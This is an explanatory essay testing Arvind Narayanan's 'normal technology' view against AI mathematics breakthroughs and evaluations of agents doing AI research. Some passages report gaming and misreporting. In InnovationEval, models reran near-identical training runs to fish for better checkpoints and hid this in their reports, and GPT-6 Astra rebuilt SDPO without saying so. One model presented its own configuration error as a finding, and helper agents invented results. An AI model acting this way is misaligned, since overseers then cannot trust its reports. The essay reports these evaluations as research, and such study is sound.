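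Narayanan's confidence rests partly on what he thinks people should allow. He said it would be dystopian for AI to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the AI was aligned, meaning that it did what people intended. He expects that preventing this will take policy, politics and hard work. Preventing it may be a good goal, but if that takes hard work, it could still happen. The talk therefore makes a reasonable case that human work could survive a laboratory breakthrough, but a weaker case that it would.

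### From limits on power to removing bottlenecks

The argument about outside limits is older than the talk. In April 2025, Narayanan discussed the original essay on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), he said that power depends on both an AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and that "environment is something that we control". That September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems themselves, so AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. The quoted phrase again combines a forecast with a recommendation.

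On 9 October 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Narayanan for another New York Times podcast, The Ezra Klein Show. The episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, took its title from the same distinction. Klein asked whether AI is a kind of "alien mind", so different that history offers no guide to it, or close enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map. He had previously contrasted *AI 2027* with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, as *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes in the political science newsletter Programmable Mutter.

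In November, Narayanan helped to start a non-profit around the idea, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They divide opinion about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. In their scheme, many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules. STABL aims to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

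In Seoul, Narayanan used clinical trials to show why a superintelligence could not quickly cure disease. The STABL announcement uses the same example but treats the bottleneck as "only the *starting point* of analysis". STABL's founders want to know whether anyone can make drug testing faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations or by reforming regulators. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

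This brings Narayanan somewhat closer to his opponents, since both now expect that people could ease some of the bottlenecks, though they still disagree about who would do it. The AI Futures Project imagines companies using superintelligence to get past institutions, while STABL wants the institutions to reform themselves. But slower institutions give workers longer to adapt, so if STABL succeeded in speeding institutions up, it would also weaken the reassurance Narayanan offered at ICML. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning if self-improvement is closer than they think.

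## Creativity and the AI results in mathematics

In Seoul, Narayanan used creativity to show how far AI still was from matching people. He called it "the epitome of an unverifiable task", because nobody understands human creativity well enough to write a clear test for it. According to the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, he meant the "Eureka moment", when someone finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated fields or problems. He said that language models "seem to be nowhere close to that", apart perhaps from a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős problems.

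In the five months after the talk, AI systems solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. These results are directly relevant to Narayanan's second argument, because he gave creativity as one of the main reasons AI could not soon replace the world's AI researchers.

### Why he thought creativity was far off

Narayanan's explanation starts with representations, the internal forms in which a mind or a model holds what it knows. Deep learning greatly improved AI's representations for perception, so a model can recognise a dog from any angle. He thinks AI has more or less caught up with people in perception, but not in the representations people use for reasoning and creative work.

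Narayanan took one hypothesis from the AI researcher François Chollet, who has argued that people build their concepts from a few "atoms of meaning". Someone who grasps what a leak is, for instance, can apply the idea to a bucket, a budget or a secret. He added that a limited memory may be an advantage, because people can't store every case and so have to find compact ideas that cover many. Language models can store and retrieve far more patterns than people can. He thinks this helps them in studies that compare their creativity with people's, and so hides their real weakness.

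He also suggested that people improve their representations while they work on a problem. A mathematician who is stuck can sleep on a problem and see it differently the next day, which Narayanan said today's AI systems can't do. He had expected researchers in continual learning, who study how models could keep learning after training, to be working on this, but he found that they mostly try to stop models from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones, and think more about facts and skills than about representations.

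He told the audience that these were "just hypotheses" and needed testing. He was more confident about the claim they were meant to explain, that models were nowhere near Eureka moments. There was no agreed test of creativity, so his main evidence for that claim was that AI had made few famous discoveries, a record that could change quickly.

### The exception he allowed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had rediscovered or verified an old solution. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows that by 17 October 2026 the list had grown to 1,221 problems, of which mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 576. Of those, 313 had a version in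 Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The most famous of these results came seven weeks before the talk. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled a question Erdős asked in 1946: if someone places n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Call the largest possible number u(n). Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any ε > 0, however small,

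u(n) < n^(1 + ε)

once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to show that for some fixed ε there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs.

TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that the model did so with class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger number systems, and notes that specialists in number theory and combinatorial geometry rarely talk to each other. Linking the two fields sounds much like one of Narayanan's Eureka moments, but they were already connected on this problem. Erdős's own grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many different ways. The model took that connection much further than anyone had before.

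### From July to November

Less than two weeks after the talk, Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in areas from coding theory to quantum complexity. The computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices.

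Some experts still agreed with Narayanan in late August. *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026) called some of the results stunning but said AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September, an OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The model had earlier work to build on. In 2013, Hou and Luo had used computer simulations to find a similar breakdown in a simpler set of equations, for a fluid inside a cylinder, according to Quanta Magazine.

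On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, by Retraction Watch's count, that solve or make progress on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved roughly 6%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt. The company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research at this level.

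Two larger results followed on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) covers a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians already knew that this conjecture would imply two other central conjectures in analysis. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day. The second result is a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

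More results in theoretical computer science followed in late November. OpenAI released solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The algorithm's number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds that in the same week Anthropic released a proof for a problem that computer scientists had treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

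### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published the best-known result of all on 20 November. As Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is about the zeta function, which one can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over all primes p:

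ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p^(−s)).

These formulas work when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which would keep the primes close to their expected density.

In August, an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but in the process it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Just over three months later, Alpöge and internal Claude models had the full proof.

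These results came at an unprecedented rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent rate is about 70 times the earlier average.

The analysis found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes discover by trying a great many cases. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

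### What the new ideas were

Reactions from mathematicians who recognised their own work in the solutions are better evidence of creativity than the number of problems solved. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses to the October release, Roman Sauer described a trick that he had used several times in unexpected places. He replaces a manifold (a curved space such as the surface of a ball, or its equivalent in more dimensions) with an object made of many layers, and studies the layers with tools much like those of probability. The construction comes from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems.

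Sauer and Sabine Braun had applied the trick to a problem about large-scale curvature in one paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

So for these two problems, the new idea was that a known tool would work somewhere its inventors had not tried it. Sauer had already applied the tool from ergodic theory to geometry, so the model did not make that connection. But people make many discoveries this way, and Sauer mentioned the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. By Narayanan's definition, finding the same tool useful for two very different problems looks like a Eureka moment. Sauer wrote within two days of the release, but few people were better placed to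 judge.

Tim Santens was equally surprised by one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had thought of as "complete science fiction". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the papers contained "clever new ideas", and he expected mathematicians who understood them to do all sorts of new things with them. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that AI systems had often supplied the core insights, though he co-founded Anthropic and has a stake in that view.

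Nobody can yet say the same about the Riemann proof, because nobody has been able to read it. Alpöge released it only as Lean code. His attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof may contain a brilliant connection between distant fields, or it may consist of an enormous number of ordinary steps.

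Chollet's idea might explain the length of the proof. If people need compact concepts because they can't hold much in mind, a system without that limit might reach the same theorem by a much longer route. Formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones, so the code may still contain a short idea that someone will extract. If it doesn't, Narayanan would be right that AI thinks differently from people, but wrong that this keeps it from making great discoveries.

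His other hypothesis is also harder to rely on now. Even if a model can't change its representations overnight, it can write down intermediate results, define new objects and build on them later, much as mathematicians do with a notebook. The Riemann proof is a library of such results and definitions, with 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

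### What a machine-checked proof settles

Despite the proof's length, other people verified it in only about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independent programs then checked every step.

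One of those programs was con-leche, a proof checker that Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He nevertheless wrote con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

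All this supports one of Narayanan's main claims, that AI does best at verifiable tasks, because proving a conjecture written in Lean is about as verifiable as a task can be. On that reading, his framework would predict the results in mathematics, and researchers can learn little from them about work that no machine can check.

But checking a proof is very different from finding one. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a system that guessed at random and checked the results would never finish. If the system chose the right move 90% of the time, one attempt would succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99%, it would succeed about once in three attempts. A reliable checker makes a low success rate useful because it picks out the attempt that worked. But the system still needs a very good sense of which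 moves are worth trying, much of which people would call creativity in a mathematician.

Narayanan's argument therefore has a gap. He reasoned that AI will be slow to become creative because nobody can verify creativity, but in mathematics it is enough to verify the proof. A company can reward a model for each correct proof, and the model can learn which kinds of ideas tend to work even though nobody can define a good idea.

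The models also did not always depend on Lean while looking for a solution. OpenAI says that for its ten August results, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and that the model wrote the Lean versions afterwards. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The models can evidently search for ideas in ordinary mathematical language, so some of this ability is more likely to carry over to subjects where checking is slower and less certain.

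His judgement that models were nowhere close to Eureka moments now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. He allowed an exception for narrow areas, but OpenAI's October results alone covered most broad areas of the subject. He might reply that he was also talking about scientific invention, where a new idea often has to survive years of experiments. That reply would be stronger for much of biology or engineering than for AI research, where a computer can run many of the experiments.

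Narayanan does not appear to have written about the results since. They best fit the version of his view he gave in July, that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. Settling a famous conjecture is an extreme example of such a task, and this version makes no exception for tasks that take creativity.

### Who chooses the problems

In almost all of these cases, people had stated the problem first, and some of the problems were difficult to state. Erdős left several of his ambiguous, and Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each before anyone could count it as solved. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". A proof checker can't be used to judge whether a conjecture is worth proving, so this part of mathematics remains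 open-ended in the talk's terms.

Braverman (2026) builds on this in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. He objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, and wants them to decide what they will make happen. This is close to Narayanan's advice that people should steer while machines row. Braverman's argument is a good reason for mathematicians to keep choosing the questions, but it doesn't show that AI would choose worse ones. If a model can learn which steps lead to a proof, it may also be able to learn which conjectures turn out to be useful, since past mathematics contains many examples of both.

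Choosing the questions may also occupy fewer people than answering them did. Williams wrote that the ability to solve problems had been a distinguishing feature of a mathematician, and that its loss felt like the end of an era. Henry Bradford worried about the next generation, because learning the craft takes years and young people may no longer have a reason to do it. Narayanan had told his audience that this was the best time to build skills. That advice is harder to follow in mathematics, where the skill that used to earn young people a reputation is now the one AI supplies most easily.

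What the mathematics results mean for AI researchers depends largely on how closely their work resembles proving a stated theorem. Some of it does, as when Anthropic's agents worked towards a score that people had defined in advance. Agents have shown much weaker judgement when they had to decide which experiments were worth running and what the results meant.

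## Tests of whether AI agents can do AI research

AI researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer, unlike someone proving a stated theorem. Narayanan said in his Seoul keynote that his group was still testing whether agents could do this kind of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which has Narayanan among its 24 authors, reported the result on 10 August. The agents did all the engineering, but the experts who graded the agents' two papers rejected both.

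The test is part of CRUX, a project for open-world evaluations, which use long, messy real-world tasks. In an earlier CRUX experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it on its own.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Most earlier tests of whether agents can do AI research gave them a score to improve. A few developers instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewing is erratic, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

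In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another major AI conference. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether people can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

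The other, from the University of Toronto, is about models such as TabPFN that make predictions from tables of data, like medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that went off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, without seeing the correct answers for the new data. It also had to explain why its method suited this kind of model better than others.

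Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had a virtual computer, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits, and a five-day deadline. Each could also start helper agents and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a helper that was given only the finished paper. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

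### Two rejections

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agent working on personality chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), trained a model on examples of each, and measured success mainly by counting words typical of the trait. David Africa, who graded the paper, pointed out that this could be circular, because training on cheerful text will produce more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed. He also thought the main result was close to an admission that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method.

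The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he knew from experience that those particular signals do fail. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On artificial data, the alarm beat two existing detectors, scoring 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5. On real data, its score fell to 0.60. Nguyen thought the method was either identical to one earlier paper's method or a fraction of another's.

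Both graders were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Africa also found one result significant. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, and the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Later, a new experiment seemed to reverse that agent's main finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake.

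### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the logs. The agents had poor judgement about what a good paper needs. They started with their most ambitious ideas but abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The TabPFN agent used naturally shifted data only in its last set of experiments, to support a conclusion it had already reached.

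The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its AI reviewers recommended a weak reject every time. In response, it mostly added qualifications or claimed less. Africa saw the same pattern in the other run, where the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Neither agent was good at starting over. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. It could have given the question to a new helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it set out to argue that the task was impossible. The set-up may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

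The agents also managed their resources badly. One spent just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. One declared itself finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers suspect that models learn from human writing how much work fits into an hour, and so don't plan for the hundreds of revisions they could make to a paper in an afternoon.

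Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### A second model, and what colleagues had expected

To check that OpenClaw was not the cause of the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Sol clearly improved on the earlier result by finding a real dataset that had shifted naturally, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

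The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after two pilot runs. The model showed some of the same weaknesses, such as making sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators forecast the chance that the agents would produce a paper the original authors would rate at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause of any failure, which fits what happened. They were too pessimistic about other problems. Of the eleven who answered, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix and seven expected it to cherry-pick results, but the team found neither. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main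 agent caught every case.

### Reviews by AI

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agent's own reviewer called the five personality traits "hand-picked", as Africa did, and pointed out that the TabPFN agent had no grounds for a general claim of failure. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The AI reviews also listed serious flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

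If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a company could use it to reward a model during training, and some of the research Narayanan calls open-ended would become verifiable in practice. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't tell how accurate the reviewers are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak papers would be a fairly easy way to find out.

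### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, the collaborators' median estimate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With a 50% chance, both would still fail 25% of the time. The scores and logs are better evidence, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same weaknesses appeared in the pilots and with a second model.

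The graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Africa complained, in a note he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his own paper. He and Nguyen are also co-authors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, who helped run it, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. The team acknowledges that some of its core members have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. Still, a possibly circular measure and a score that drops to 0.60 on real data are problems regardless of who points them out. The AI reviewers also had no methods of their own to defend.

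The scaffold is a more serious worry. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory. The team saw no sign that the agent with more restarts made different kinds of mistakes. Some outside experts thought that a scaffold with firmer controls would solve part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature report. That seems plausible for page limits and unspent budgets, but it is harder to see how firmer controls would have helped the personality agent choose traits worth studying.

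Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.8. The team planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, though it noted that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Other groups have tested some of the newer models using different test designs.

### Trying to match a human innovation

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval, a test that measures how far agents fall short. An agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch then compares the improvement from the agent's technique with the improvement from a recent human invention the agent has never seen. In the first round, the human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO),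 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

The score is the agent's gain over a strong existing method, divided by SDPO's gain over the same method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose technique reached 51.5 would get 15%. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, which may partly reflect the limits Anthropic had placed on the model.

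Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless technique's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that both models understood this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

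Sol had behaved well in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval it had a number to beat, which may explain why it behaved differently there, though there are too few runs to be sure. If so, people most need to check an agent's claims on the tasks that companies can score most easily.

Epoch also tried newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the agents struggle both to come up with ideas and to make a known idea work as well as its inventors did, even though, as Kirgis and colleagues found, they can run experiments without help.

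SDPO is a demanding standard, however, because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most people who spent 3,000 hours of computing in search of a new training technique would probably not match it either. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but say that progress has been exceptionally fast.

### Choosing the next experiment

Agents did much better on the test in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test measures only the last two, separately from programming skill.

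The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports back. The Researcher then decides what to try next, and can use up to 40 hours of chip time over 120 hours. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts.

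Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same budget and coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is a multiplier: the computing the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing the model needed. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore probably better than the best of a few specialists, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did.

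The frontier models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' did not accelerate, doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right because research gets harder as it goes on. If a score rises by one point each time the computing doubles, a model that is twice as efficient finishes one point higher, and one that is eight times as efficient finishes only three points higher.

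TasteVal suggests that agents have some research judgement, because choosing which experiment to run next is a large part of a researcher's job. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. After each experiment, the Researcher can see how well its latest attempt scored. The personality agent had no such score, and one of Africa's objections was to the measure it invented for itself.

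### Agents that work with people

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of people and AI working together. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model.

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so the result can't come from people choosing different work once they have a better tool, a problem that can distort surveys and company records. But the test compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The task is also verifiable, and Narayanan would expect AI to help most with tasks of that kind.

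Epoch has a broader test, based on its staff's own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet.

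The models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

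A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Models several months older showed similar weaknesses in the shadow evaluation.

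A model that scores 82% could still be close to success. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 82%, it meets all ten about 14% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. A modest rise in the average score could therefore turn many failed tasks into finished ones. Hong and colleagues have already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that work.

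METR found a similar gap in an update to its capability tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is close to the work Narayanan expects researchers to move into. But METR's researchers do this for a living, so they may be unusually strict judges.

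### Why the results differ

| Test | What the agent had to do | Measure of success | People's part during the work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a research question and write a paper | Grades from the original authors | Almost none | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |
| InnovationEval, described by Owen and Bye | Invent a training technique | Share of a human invention's gain | None | 15% at most, adjusted for training time |
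| TasteVal by Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose and interpret experiments | Automatic score | None | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
| Uplift pilot by METR | Help a person make a program faster | Running time | A person works throughout | 1.8 times as fast as with an older model |
| Epoch's own work, described by Hong | Do tasks that employees do | People's grading against a list of requirements | None | 82% for the best model |

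Much of the disagreement comes from how each test measures success. An agent that sees a reliable score after each attempt soon discovers its bad ideas. In the shadow evaluation, a bad decision about data on the first day could ruin all the later work, and the agent would have no score to show the mistake. The same agent could therefore do well on TasteVal and badly in a shadow evaluation.

InnovationEval shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since its agents had a score to work towards and still did badly. They also faced a harder comparison, with an idea good enough to publish, whereas TasteVal compares a model with the best of a few people limited to 40 hours of chip time. TasteVal's best model, Opus 5.5, is also newer than the models that attempted InnovationEval without knowing the answer.

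People set the task in all of these tests, so none of them tests whether an agent can choose its own research programme. Even in the shadow evaluation, the personality agent was told which kinds of evidence to produce. The tests also cover only part of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at AI companies, including keeping large groups of chips working and noticing when a training run goes wrong. It warns against extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure.

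A person's involvement can also hide an agent's worst weakness, which is persisting with a plan that isn't working. In METR's pilot, someone could notice a dead end and change direction, while the agent in the TabPFN test stayed with its plan for four days. If an hour of a researcher's attention each day were enough to prevent that, agents could speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. None of these tests tried such part-time supervision on an open-ended question, although it is the arrangement closest to Narayanan's idea of co-superintelligence.

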